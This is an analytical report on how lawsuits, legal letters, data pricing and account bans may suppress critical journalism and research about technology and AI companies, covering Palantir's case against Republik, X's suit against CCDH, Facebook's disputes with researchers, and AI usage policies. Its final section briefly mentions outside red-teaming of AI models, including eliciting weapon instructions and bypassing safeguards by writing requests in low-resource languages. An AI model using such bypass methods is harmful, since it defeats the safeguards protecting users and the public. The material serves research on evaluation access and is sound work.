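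Finally, the effect should be weaker where the law protects speakers. Defamation plaintiffs face much heavier burdens in the United States than in Australia. *Defamation law's chilling effect* (Dent and Kenyon, 2004) compared more than 1,400 newspaper articles from the two countries. The American articles contained apparently defamatory allegations at nearly three times the Australian rate, and Australian papers seemed particularly reluctant to make allegations about companies. However, the two countries' newspapers differ in other ways, and more allegations might also mean more false ones.

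A comparison within one country removes some of those differences. Stanig (2015), in *Regulation of Speech and Media Coverage of Corruption*, compared Mexican states with different defamation laws and found that local newspapers gave corruption significantly less attention where the law was more repressive. Something else, such as a powerful governor, might still have caused both the harsher law and the reduced coverage. Stanig therefore also used instrumental variables, a method that uses only the differences in the law that result from an outside factor, which should affect coverage only through the law.

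The prediction that critical findings will be scarcer under strict libel laws is the most useful one for separating flak from lost access. When a company both threatens critics and cuts off their access, either action could explain why they go quiet about that company at the expected time. High data prices, like legal threats, hurt poor researchers most. But data costs the same under strict and lenient libel laws, so its price can't easily explain a shortage of critical findings under the strict ones.

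### Designs that could provide an answer

The simplest design compares coverage before and after a threat, but it can easily go wrong. In *Press Freedom and Reporting on Corruption*, Swami, Romero and Wibbels (2024) used a language model to classify more than 110 million news articles from 62 developing countries, and compared the 18 months before and after new restrictions on the press. Reporting on corruption showed no clear change in 15 countries that had passed restrictive laws, but it declined in four that had changed how they regulate the media, for example by appointing a new head of the regulator.

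Neither result is easy to interpret. A law can take a long time to pass, so editors may have adjusted before it took effect, which would hide the harm. In the four countries where coverage fell, governments had acted while corruption's share of the news was growing. Interest in a scandal usually fades, so coverage might have fallen somewhat without any new regulation. Companies also tend to send lawyers' letters when bad publicity is at its height, so some of the drop in coverage after a letter might have happened without it.

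Coverage of a scandal fades even without threats, so researchers need a comparison group. Suppose monthly coverage of a threatening company falls from 20 articles to 12, while coverage of a similar company that had a similar scandal but threatened nobody falls from 20 to 14. The first fell by eight and the second by six, so the threat explains about two of the lost articles. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if coverage of both companies would have changed by the same amount without the threat, which researchers can partly check by seeing whether coverage of the two followed the same trend beforehand.

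*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) applied the method to contracts that forbid employees to speak about their employer. In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois weakened these contracts where they covered misconduct at work. The study followed 2,293 listed firms from 2018 to 2021 and compared those based in the three states with the rest. After the laws took effect, firms in the three states gained 0.243 business-press articles a quarter relative to the others, or about 6% of the average of 3.9.

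Several details support the explanation. Coverage of the two groups had not differed significantly in the year before the laws. The increase came from negative articles and from subjects such as legal disputes and crime, while financial news, which the laws shouldn't have affected, didn't change. More articles also cited employees as sources. But only three states changed their laws, and the pandemic began halfway through the period, so something else specific to those states could account for part of the increase.

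The same laws also changed what workers wrote themselves. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) describes a study of millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. After the laws narrowed the agreements, average ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The drawbacks section of reviews grew about 8% longer, while the advantages section stayed the same length.

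These agreements aren't flak, because employees sign them before anyone has published anything. But the two studies offer a way to measure silence without asking people to admit it, by seeing what they say after a legal risk is lifted. *Chilling Effects from Anti-SLAPP Laws* (Schaufele, 2022) uses the same kind of design to study those laws, which American states and Canadian provinces adopted at different times.

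Surveys can cover the early stages, when there is no article to count. The best model is Kempner's *The Chilling Effect* (2008), which started with a list of everyone involved. In 2003 Republican members of Congress challenged research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, mostly for work on sexual behaviour, and a list of more than 250 grants then reached the agency. The agency defended all of them, and no scientist lost funding. Kempner later sent a survey to all 162 scientists concerned, and 82 replied.

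Of those who replied, 51% said they now removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of their applications. Another 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and four people had changed jobs. About 10% said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the work, though they also censored themselves.

Kempner knew how many people had not replied, so a reader can calculate the lowest and highest possible figures. The 17% who reported dropping a study were 14 people. If none of the 80 who didn't reply had dropped one, the true figure would be 9% of the 162, and if all of them had, it would be 58%. Even the lower figure is well above zero. The same calculation is impossible for Doe and Whittaker's survey because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. But Kempner had no comparison group, so the only evidence that the controversy caused the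 scientists to drop studies is what they said about their own decisions.

For AI, the list could be everyone who has published a test of a particular company's product, or everyone who once had access to the company's data. Each person would report which projects they had abandoned, when, and why, with lack of data and lack of money among the options. They could supply a draft or a letter as evidence. The answers would show directly how many of the ten missing studies in the worked example were abandoned for each reason.

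Researchers could also pair a company that has often threatened critics with one that rarely has. The two should sell similar products to similar customers and be equally easy for outsiders to test. Researchers would then follow projects on each company from grant applications or conference abstracts to publication and press coverage. The main obstacle is that there are few large AI companies, and hardly any two are alike. A study of a dozen pairs could detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one.

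### Car recalls as a model

*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Management Science, 2021) measures another of Herman and Chomsky's filters, advertising, in this way. It examines how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly with them over the previous two years.

Recalls suit this purpose because each is a known event that a newspaper either reports or doesn't. The researchers therefore had a list of what newspapers could have covered. Anyone asking how many critical findings about AI never appeared lacks such a list. The researchers also didn't need any editor to admit to favouring an advertiser, because an influence that can't be seen in a single article can still show up across many.

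The other advantage is that advertisers and readers want opposite things. If many of a newspaper's readers drive one make of car, its manufacturer may advertise heavily there, but those readers also have more reason than most to want news of its recalls. If readers' interests had determined coverage, heavier advertising should have gone along with more coverage of recalls, but the study found that it went along with less.

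Other results fit the same explanation. The effect was especially strong for severe recalls, which do the most damage to a manufacturer's reputation. It was weaker where newspapers competed with one another for readers, and stronger where they competed with online platforms for advertising. The study also offers suggestive evidence that less coverage of recalls is associated with more fatal accidents. It doesn't establish how the influence worked. A manufacturer may have complained to the newspaper, which would be flak, or the editors may have gone easy on a major advertiser without receiving any complaint.

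To adapt the design to flak, a researcher would replace advertising with a company's record of threatening the press and ask whether newspapers cover its failures less than similar failures at other companies. Recalls of driverless cars would be a good place to start, because regulators publish them whether or not journalists are interested. There is usually no official notice for a biased risk score or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, so the researcher would have to compile a list of such failures from court records, regulators' files and customer complaints. The list would have to exclude press reports as a source, because they would miss the failures that newspapers never covered.

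## Lawsuits and legal letters against news outlets

In January 2026 Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software, took the small Swiss online magazine Republik to court over two articles about Palantir's attempts to win government customers. Palantir wanted Republik to publish the company's replies to 23 passages and, unlike ShotSpotter, did not ask for money. The court examined each passage separately, so an outsider can check more of this dispute than is usually possible.

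### What Republik reported

Palantir's software joins separate databases so that users can search them together and see connections between people, places and events. The company's customers include armies, intelligence services, police forces and the US immigration agency ICE. Republik and WAV, a nonprofit group of investigative reporters, wanted to know whether Swiss authorities used the software too. They filed 59 requests under the freedom of information law and asked 41 federal offices for every record that mentioned Palantir. Four offices refused. The work took a year, according to a Guardian feature that Riemens (2026) copied to a mailing list.

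*Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb* (Fichter, Meyer and colleagues, 8 December 2025) reported that Palantir had spent seven years trying to sell its software to Swiss federal authorities, which had turned it away at least nine times. Some offices did not need the software. The health office chose a competitor to monitor Covid vaccinations, partly because its press department thought Palantir too controversial. The office that handles reports of money laundering thought using the software would probably be illegal.

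The most damaging document was an internal report of about 20 pages that army staff gave the head of the army in December 2024. They called the software's capabilities impressive but recommended looking for alternatives. They warned that the American government and its intelligence services might be able to see sensitive Swiss data. Palantir has said such a leak is technically impossible, and the defence ministry told Republik that the wording reflected a precautionary weighing of risks. The report is good evidence of why the army stayed away from Palantir, but it doesn't show that any data leaked.

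The next day the same reporters published *Warum Palantir zum Risiko für die Schweiz wird* (2025). It covers Palantir's Zurich office, where about 60 people work, and the foreign ministry's interest in the company because of its activities in Gaza.

Palantir objected publicly soon afterwards. heise online's *Palantir vs. the "Republik"* quotes Courtney Bowman, head of the company's privacy and civil liberties department, as calling the articles "full of distortions, insinuations, and borderline conspiracy theories". Bowman said that the army's report relied on a limited set of search-engine results and that Republik had repeated it too uncritically. That is a serious objection to the report, but Bowman gave no evidence for it.

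### Why Palantir asked for a reply

Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from the 80-page judgment of Zurich's commercial court (Handelsgericht des Kantons Zürich), *Urteil vom 4. Juni 2026*. On 29 December Palantir sent Republik two letters, one for each article, with the replies it wanted published. Republik refused by email the next day. Palantir's lawyer tried again, and on 6 January Republik refused a second time, giving a brief reason for each passage. Palantir went to court on 19 January.

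Swiss law leaves little time to sue for a right of reply. Someone who wants a reply published must send the text to the publisher within 20 days of learning of the article and, if the publisher refuses, has about 20 days to go to court. Palantir filed on the twentieth day after the first refusal, so the speed of the lawsuit is poor evidence that the company wanted to intimidate anyone.

A claimant can get a reply published only if the disputed passage states a fact, meaning something that evidence could prove or disprove, rather than an opinion. The passage must also affect the claimant directly, by putting that person or company in a bad light with a considerable number of readers. The reply has to be short and answer the disputed fact with another fact. A publisher can refuse a reply if it proves that the reply is obviously false, but even serious doubts aren't enough.

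The court therefore doesn't decide whether the article is true. Daniel Binswanger, Republik's co-editor-in-chief, told heise online that the question is "whether another version of the facts could also be possible". This test is easier for a company to pass than the one in a defamation case, where the article's truth usually matters.

Techdirt's *Thin-Skinned Palantir Loses Its Bid To Bully A Swiss Magazine* (2026) argues more bluntly that Palantir avoided defamation law because it knew it would lose. Palantir left much of the reporting unchallenged, which fits this explanation. But a company with a strong defamation case might also choose the right of reply, since it is quick and doesn't require proof that the article was wrong. Palantir's own explanation was that the right of reply exists to give the public balanced information. A spokeswoman told heise online that the company sought only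 a "concise and appropriate counterstatement" and rejected any suggestion that it was trying to intimidate the press.

Republik disagreed that the replies Palantir wanted were "concise". Its managing director, Katharina Hemmer, told the Financial Times that Palantir had wanted a very lengthy statement added to each article, according to remarks reproduced in Techdirt's *Palantir Sues Swiss Magazine For Accurately Reporting*. The court's findings mostly support Hemmer. The court criticised one of the replies for being much longer than a correction needed to be and for including complaints about which of the company's answers the reporters had chosen to print.

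### One reply out of 23

The court refused 22 of the 23 replies, often for several reasons, in a judgment dated 4 June 2026. The result became public on 12 June.

| What Republik published | What Palantir wanted to reply | Main reasons for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir ran a "big sales campaign" and the authorities rebuffed it | The contacts were mostly about logistics | The wording is opinion, and Palantir didn't dispute the facts beneath it |
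| The software gives armies information that influences decisions to kill | Armies use it for maintenance, logistics, readiness and operations, and analyse their own data | The reply doesn't contradict the claim |
| A UN rapporteur's report suggests that Israeli targeting systems may use Palantir's technology | Palantir has no connection with those systems | A suspicion isn't a statement of fact, and the article already contained the denial |
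| ICE is "hunting" migrants | ICE is a public authority that enforces the law | The passage is about ICE, not Palantir |
| Palantir has a reputation for being "very secretive" | It is no more secretive than similar software companies | The passage describes an impression that nobody can prove or disprove |

Palantir also misread parts of Republik's reporting. Republik had written that its information requests produced dozens of *Treffer* (search hits), but Palantir's reply treated these as *Treffen* (meetings). Palantir complained elsewhere that readers would think it had avoided critical questions, although Republik had described its conversation with the company's managers as "astonishingly open".

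The exception was a sentence about Foundry, one of Palantir's main products. Republik had written that Palantir originally developed it for the United States to fight insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq. Palantir wanted to reply that it had developed Foundry as a general-purpose product for commercial customers. This reply was short and factual, and it answered a factual claim that could plainly affect the company's reputation.

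Republik could block the reply only by showing that it was obviously false. It submitted a screenshot of a YouTube video, but the image showed only a subtitle on a white background, and the video was no longer online. It also submitted company material containing the phrase "battle-tested". The judges answered that a company can develop software for civilian customers and test it in war later. In a later submission, Republik cited a Palantir slide presentation to argue that Foundry had "originated in counter-terrorism and defence". The court ruled that this argument came too late and that the phrase was too vague to settle the matter anyway.

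Republik therefore had to publish a reply from Palantir stating that Republik's claim "is false", although the judges had concluded that Foundry's origin remained unclear. Readers who don't know the law could easily mistake the reply for a court-approved correction. The court did remove Palantir's sentence saying that the whole article contained factual inaccuracies. The reply must stay under the article as long as the article is online, and Republik may add only whether it stands by its version and which sources it used.

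Some reports of the ruling made the opposite mistake. Kurz (2026), in *„Die Republik“ setzt sich gegen Palantir durch*, wrote that the court had found Republik's account of the facts largely correct, but the court made no such finding. Palantir had every reason to object to the articles, yet it didn't deny that it had sought federal customers for seven years without reaching an agreement. That is better evidence that the articles were accurate.

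Palantir said it welcomed the court's confirmation of its right to publish a counterstatement, according to a Financial Times report carried by Swissinfo (*Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine*). It later told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that it would not appeal (*Palantir akzeptiert Urteil im Streit mit «Republik»*).

### What the case did to Republik

The court's fee was 9,000 Swiss francs (about $11,000), of which Palantir had to pay 95% and Republik the remaining 450 francs. Palantir also had to pay Republik 9,900 francs towards Republik's legal expenses. Zurich courts calculate that payment from an official scale, so it may not match what Republik's lawyer charged. The case was still far cheaper than a British libel defence.

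The lawsuit still took the magazine a lot of work. Between February and April, Republik filed three written submissions defending 23 passages, some of them disputed over a single word. At a magazine of this size, reporters and editors could have spent that time on other stories. Even a lawsuit that asks for no damages can be a burden, and Palantir added to it by seeking so many replies that had little chance of being granted.

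The publicity worked against Palantir. Before the ruling, Binswanger told heise online that the offers of donations and expressions of solidarity were "gigantic" and that no earlier story had drawn a similar response. Adrienne Fichter, one of the reporters, announced as adfichter that Republik's articles were available in English and outside the paywall. Foreign newspapers, including The Guardian and the Financial Times, covered the case. Journalists call this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

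It is less clear whether Republik gained subscribers. heise online reported a little over 30,000 before the ruling, and SRF reported about 36,000 in late June. Both figures are rounded and may have been counted differently, so the difference isn't reliable evidence of growth.

Both articles stayed up, and more people heard of the army's report than if Palantir had done nothing, so the pressure did not keep this finding from the public. But Republik was well placed to resist. It carries no advertising, so Palantir had no advertisers to pressure, and its income comes mainly from subscribers, most of whom are also members of the cooperative behind it. An editor who received the same letters at Ringier, a large Swiss publisher that uses Palantir's software, would have had to consider that business relationship as well as the legal costs.

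Press groups regarded the lawsuit as an attack. In *Switzerland*, a statement issued while the case was pending, the European Federation of Journalists called the lawsuit a potential SLAPP, and its president, Maja Sever, described it as an attempt to discourage any critical analysis of Palantir. The International Press Institute's statement on the ruling, also titled *Switzerland*, welcomed limits on using the right of reply "as a weapon against public interest journalism". Neither group had evidence of what Palantir's managers intended.

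This was mild flak in its remedy and target. Palantir sued the publisher rather than the reporters, asked for corrections rather than money, and stopped when it lost. But it did worse at identifying errors. When heise online asked which inaccuracies it meant, the company did not send the corrections it was demanding, and most of the corrections it put to the court responded to opinions or insinuations. Palantir would have had a much better claim to be correcting the record if it had asked only for the Foundry reply.

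### How many such lawsuits there are

Until recently nobody had counted SLAPPs across the United States. In November 2025 First Amendment Watch, a free-speech group at New York University, launched a database called the SLAPP Back Initiative. It recorded 500 cases for 2024, 69 of them involving the media, according to CJR's *The SLAPP Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* (2025).

"Media" here includes book publishers, documentary filmmakers, production companies and social media influencers, as well as news outlets and individual journalists. The other cases were brought against people such as activists, politicians, whistleblowers and customers who had left bad reviews.

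The database includes a lawsuit if a judge cites an anti-SLAPP law in it. This makes counting practical, because nobody has to guess why the plaintiff sued. But twelve states have no such law, so the count excludes suits there, including one that nearly bankrupted a small Wisconsin newspaper. It also excludes cases that settle before a judge cites the law and threatening letters that never lead to a lawsuit. Jared Schroeder, who studies SLAPPs at the University of Missouri, is confident that the true number is higher.

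The rule can also overcount, because a judge may cite an anti-SLAPP law and then decide that the plaintiff has a reasonable case. Judges dismissed 46 of the 69 media cases, or about two-thirds, at least in part. They dismissed 49% of all 500, which implies a rate of about 46% for the cases that didn't involve the media. Schroeder takes these figures as evidence that most suits against the press are frivolous. The figures are consistent with that, but a dismissed lawsuit can still contain a valid complaint, as ShotSpotter's did about the coordinates. News organisations may also win more often because they can afford better lawyers than someone sued over an online review.

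CJR gives no breakdown by industry, so the number of AI companies among the plaintiffs is unknown. The database contains 69 cases against the American media from 2024, covering politics, crime, business and every other subject, so AI companies brought at most that many of the recorded cases. Lawsuits alone are therefore unlikely to explain a large gap in American reporting on AI. If legal pressure has a large effect, most of it must come from letters, from suits the database misses, or from journalists who avoid stories they expect to cause trouble.

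The risk of a lawsuit also depends on the country. The Associated Press found in 2025 that Tesla had sued at least six car owners, six bloggers and two media outlets in China over about four years because of complaints about its cars. Tesla had won all eleven cases whose verdicts the agency could establish. One owner, Zhang Yazhou, had protested publicly that her car's brakes failed, and a court ordered her to apologise and pay damages. Tesla denied that the brakes were faulty.

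Most of these disputes concerned brakes, accidents and build quality, so they provide little evidence about reporting on Tesla's driver-assistance software. But a blogger writing about that software would face the same company in the same courts. Chinese law has no actual malice requirement, so Tesla may have won these cases because the critics were wrong, because the law made them easy to beat, or for both reasons.

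### Letters that arrive before publication

Palantir's letters reached Republik after it had published, so its readers could compare the articles with the complaints. Letters that arrive before publication are much harder to study. Reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish, so the company learns what the story will claim and can answer through its press office or a law firm.

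After a legal threat, the outlet's own lawyer usually reviews the draft, or reviews it again more closely. The lawyer checks what supports each statement about the company, such as whether there is a document, whether an anonymous source would testify, and whether the reporter has put the exact accusation to the company. The reporter may have to find another source or send new questions, and the company's answers may need checking too. A newspaper with staff lawyers can do this work in-house, but a small outlet that pays a lawyer by the hour may decide that one paragraph isn't worth the fees.

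Under American law, a company's letter carries more weight if it includes evidence that the story is wrong. Judge Rennie dismissed ShotSpotter's suit partly because Vice had not seen hard evidence that contradicted its story. If a company attaches such evidence and the outlet publishes the claim unchanged, the company can later use the letter to argue that the outlet knew the claim was false. A bare denial is much weaker evidence, since almost every company denies an accusation. Editors therefore have good reason to change a story when a letter includes documents, but mostly worry about money when it contains only threats.

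The dispute between David Sacks and The New York Times shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell the two apart. Sacks, a technology investor, was advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency policy. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that Sacks's government work stood to benefit his own investments and those of his friends. Sacks had hired Clare Locke, the law firm that represented ShotSpotter, and he published its letter to the newspaper. In it, the firm accused the reporters of setting out to find a conflict of interest.

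Sacks said the reporters had spent five months on the story and moved to a new accusation each time his side disproved one. If so, the exchanges before publication kept false claims out of the newspaper, as intended. But an outlet might also drop a true accusation because it couldn't prove it well enough to satisfy a lawyer, and Sacks would presumably describe that the same way. The newspaper published the article despite the letter and kept it online. The story was about a policymaker's interests, not a failed AI product, so it is only indirectly a case of pressure on critical findings.

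Legal review also changes wording, and the Zurich judgment is a guide to which wording is safe. Republik had to publish a reply to its unqualified statement about Foundry's origins, but not to passages where it had written "possibly", described a reputation, or reported what critics alleged. A cautious lawyer who read the judgment would advise reporters to attribute and qualify more of what they write.

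That advice can improve an article. If Republik had written that Palantir's presentation traced Foundry to counter-terrorism and defence, readers would have known where the claim came from. But if a lawyer changed "the army's staff warned that American intelligence services might see Swiss data" to "some observers have raised concerns about data protection", the sentence would be safer only because it omitted who gave the warning and what the danger was. Both changes make the language more cautious, so counting words such as "may" and "allegedly" in published articles wouldn't show how much information outlets had removed because of legal threats.

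Existing surveys are a poor measure of how often legal threats stop or change news stories. The Sheffield researchers interviewed too few journalists to show this, and most of Doe and Whittaker's respondents were security researchers. Neither study separates threats by AI companies from other threats, or compares drafts from before legal review with the published versions.

Such a comparison would be the best evidence, but researchers will have trouble getting it because a lawyer's comments on a draft are normally confidential. A newsroom that released them could also help the next plaintiff, who could quote the lawyer's doubts.

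## Lawsuits and access limits against researchers

Republik got its documents about Palantir from government offices, so Palantir couldn't cut off access to them. Researchers who study social media platforms or AI models often depend on the company they are studying for their evidence. The company can sue them, as it could a newspaper, but it can also raise the price of its data or close their accounts.

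### X's lawsuit over research on hate speech

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, published several critical reports about Twitter after Elon Musk bought it and later renamed it X. CCDH claimed that the platform failed to deal with harmful posts and profited from them. Its research did not test an AI model but examined content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions about which posts to carry, label or remove.

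X sued CCDH in a California federal court in July 2023. It accused the group of breaking the platform's terms of service by scraping it, or using software to copy posts in bulk. It also claimed that CCDH had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and had caused Brandwatch, a social media analytics company, to breach its contract with X. X sought at least tens of millions of dollars because advertisers had left. According to Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*, X alleged that the reports were a "scare campaign" by activists who posed as researchers and took money from unknown individuals and foreign governments. CCDH called the suit baseless and said Musk wanted to silence criticism.

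X said CCDH's claims were false but didn't sue for defamation, which would have required X, as a public figure, to prove actual malice. To win on breach of contract, X needed to show only that CCDH had agreed to the terms, broken them and caused a loss.

CCDH replied that American law doesn't allow this workaround. HackerNoon's *Analyzing Constitutional Law in Breach of Contract Claims*, a reprint of part of the ruling, traces the principle to *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that the preacher Jerry Falwell could not avoid the actual malice test by suing over emotional distress. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit, *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, on 25 March 2024.

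The main problem with X's claim was that the loss came from what CCDH said and how advertisers reacted, not from its copying of posts. X would have lost no advertisers if CCDH had copied the posts and published nothing. It would presumably have lost the same advertisers if CCDH had read the posts one at a time and published the same reports. HackerNoon's *Recoverable Damages in the Case of X* reprints the passage in which Breyer ruled that X couldn't make CCDH pay for what other people independently did in response to CCDH's speech.

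Melda Gurakar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains that X's hacking claim failed because X had not shown the kind of loss the law covers, such as harm to computers or data. The foundation filed a brief supporting CCDH.

Breyer also reached a conclusion about X's motive, which outsiders can rarely do. Goldman's *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech* quotes him as writing that X had sued "in order to punish CCDH for CCDH publications that criticized X Corp." and perhaps to dissuade others. Breyer inferred this from X's complaint, without seeing the company's internal messages. He dismissed the case under California's anti-SLAPP law and, as Fortune (2024) reported, refused to let X rewrite its complaint.

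The decision doesn't make scraping lawful in general. Nor does it show that CCDH's reports were accurate, because X chose claims that didn't require the court to decide that. This choice also counts against X, because a company that wanted to correct the record would have had to say which findings were wrong and prove it.

X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the appeal judges appeared sceptical at a hearing on 30 September 2026. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that X could hold nonprofits liable for publishing true information. Breyer's dismissal stands unless the judges reverse it.

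### What 167 researchers said about their projects

CCDH stood by its reports, so the lawsuit didn't remove them. The lawsuit's effect on other researchers is harder to measure. At Reuters' request, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a membership group that defends research on technology's effects, surveyed 167 academics and civil society researchers in September 2023, two months after X sued.

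Sheila Dang of Reuters reported that respondents described 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled projects and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, though some researchers expected trouble getting new data. When the Coalition asked about worries, 104 of the 167 respondents (62%) mentioned possible legal action over their findings or their use of data. Josephine Lukito, a University of Texas professor who helped run the survey, gave a lower, less precise figure in CJR's *Q&A* (2023) of "about 50 percent, perhaps a little bit more".

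Most respondents cited fear of being sued as a concern, but when they explained why they had cancelled or paused studies, a majority cited changes to X's API, which researchers had used to download posts in bulk. Some later accounts instead gave fear of lawsuits as the reason researchers gave up their projects. Samuel (2025), in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*, wrote that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X, "with most citing fear of being sued".

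The cancelled, stalled and relocated projects add up to 104, and 104 respondents worried about legal action, so the two figures are easy to confuse. But the first counts projects, not people. Even if each affected project belonged to a different respondent, the two groups needn't match. All 63 respondents without an affected project could be among the worried, leaving only 41 worried people among the 104 with one. So the share of affected researchers who feared legal action could be anywhere from 39% to 100%, and even 100% wouldn't show that fear made them stop.

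In February 2023, X had given them another good reason to stop by announcing the end of free academic access. The free tool had supplied about 10 million posts a month, and the cheaper paid packages provided fewer. Nearly every researcher Dang interviewed said they couldn't afford the new prices. Lukito told CJR that Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts, was effectively defunct because it had lost access to its data.

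A former employee told Dang that the company ended free access because it urgently needed revenue and lower costs. If so, most of the lost projects ended because of a general price rise rather than flak.

Legal fear and lost data aren't fully separate, however. A researcher who can't afford the API can still scrape posts, but X had just sued CCDH for scraping. The price rise pushed more people towards scraping, the cheapest substitute, while the lawsuit made it riskier. One respondent who had been studying how people on X discuss rape moved the study to another platform, both because of the legal risk and because data collected without the API might not be scientifically valid.

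The survey result is also hard to interpret because it combines fear of a lawsuit over findings with fear of a lawsuit over data. The first is a fear of flak, but someone who worries about scraping may simply think it breaks the rules, and might worry just as much if the study were flattering. A better survey would ask about the two fears separately, and ask whether each person would restart their project if X restored free access but kept suing critics, or if it did the reverse. It would also ask when each project was cancelled, since a lawsuit filed in July can't explain a cancellation in April.

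The way the Coalition recruited respondents limits what can be inferred from the totals. It emailed its more than 300 members and mailing lists for other academic groups, such as specialists in political communication. Researchers who had just lost a project had more reason to answer than those whose work was going well, and members of a group that campaigns for data access may be more alert to threats than their colleagues. As with Doe and Whittaker's survey, people who had left the field could easily have missed the invitation, and nobody can calculate a response rate.

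The 30 cancelled projects are good evidence that X's decisions stopped some research, even if the people who reported them were unusual. Murtfeldt and colleagues also measured a fall in published Twitter studies, which suggests the same thing. But the cancellations are mainly evidence of how the price of data affected research.

### Facebook's privacy argument

Two years before X priced researchers out, Facebook was in a dispute with New York University over data that its researchers had collected without the company's help. To study political advertising, the university's Ad Observatory offered volunteers a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had targeted them.

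In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the researchers shut down the extension. They refused, and in August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its research tools. Facebook said the extension scraped its site without permission and collected information about users who had not installed it or agreed to take part. It linked its decision to the privacy programme it had to run under a 2019 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

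Facebook had reason to be careful, because a promise that data is for research doesn't protect anyone if the researcher passes it on. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic had collected data through a Facebook app, and a political consultancy had ended up with information on tens of millions of people, most of whom had never used the app.

But the argument was much weaker for advertisements. The researchers answered that the users who had not consented were advertisers, whose names Facebook displayed on the ads. The Federal Trade Commission also rejected Facebook's use of the agency's order. Samuel Levine, then acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook could have asked the researchers to stop collecting particular details. Closing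 their accounts also ended work that didn't use the extension.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, faced similar objections over a project on Instagram, which Facebook owns. About 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that recorded what appeared in their feeds, and in 2020 the group reported that Instagram seemed to favour pictures showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms of service and European data protection law. Facebook also mentioned a more formal response, which the group took as a threat to sue. Facebook denied making such a threat. AlgorithmWatch ended the project in July, saying it couldn't risk a court case against such a large company.

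Facebook's privacy argument was stronger here than in New York. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers had shared only what Instagram showed them, but an Instagram feed consists largely of posts by people who hadn't volunteered. A court might have found the project lawful or ordered changes to it, but none examined the question because AlgorithmWatch withdrew.

This is one of the clearer cases in which pressure stopped research, since the project was running and had already produced results. Outsiders know about it only because AlgorithmWatch spoke out after Facebook closed the New York researchers' accounts. The New York dispute also led to a new organization. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), researchers formed the Coalition in 2022 after Facebook, now Meta, demanded that two New York University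 researchers abandon their work.

### Terms of service and account bans at AI companies

People who test AI models can generate their own data, but they need an account to do it, and other people's conversations with a chatbot aren't public. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that these limits give AI developers more control over outside researchers than social media companies have.

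Companies can restrict research on their models through two documents. The usage policy lists what users may not do with the model, often including attempts to make it produce instructions for violence, hateful text or sexual images. The terms of service make a breach of that policy a breach of contract, for which the company can close the account or go to court. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it, and asking breaks the rules.

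Companies have good reason for such rules, because they can't easily tell whether a request for a weapon recipe comes from a researcher or from a criminal claiming to be one. If they exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research, the rules would stop nobody. This is why Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour for good-faith testing rather than an end to the restrictions.

A ban can stop more than one study, because a researcher may use the same account for all their other work on that model. Longpre and colleagues also describe less visible effects. Some researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tests a sensitive subject. Others choose safer subjects, such as text instead of shocking images, and some tell only close contacts about a fault because they don't know whether they may publish it. Companies run access programmes for approved researchers, but the paper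 reports a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps an applicant get in. That impression gives researchers a reason not to annoy the company.

These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues. They are plausible accounts from people who do the work, but they don't measure how many tests researchers abandoned. The paper also cites more than 15 studies in which outsiders found weaknesses in released models, for example by writing requests in languages with little training data. Restrictive terms hadn't stopped this kind of research altogether, though they may have stopped some of it. The paper describes the terms as of early 2024.

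The best-documented ban involves Reid Southen, a film artist. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were testing whether the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. They say Midjourney closed Southen's account after the first results appeared, then closed another that Southen opened to continue the tests. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, cite the case as evidence that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

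The timing suggests that the bans were a response to publication, but it isn't conclusive, because publishing the results also showed Midjourney who had been requesting copyrighted characters. The best test would be whether the company also banned users who made the same requests but published nothing. The bans made the work harder, but Southen and Marcus still published their findings in January 2024.

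Social media companies have closed critics' accounts too. Travis Brown, a software developer in Berlin, said in 2023 that X had terminated Brown's account after research that Brown said showed widespread far-right influence on the platform. Silicon UK's *Study* reported that Brown was suing. Unlike a banned X user, who may still be able to read some public posts, a banned chatbot user can see the model's output only if someone else shares it.

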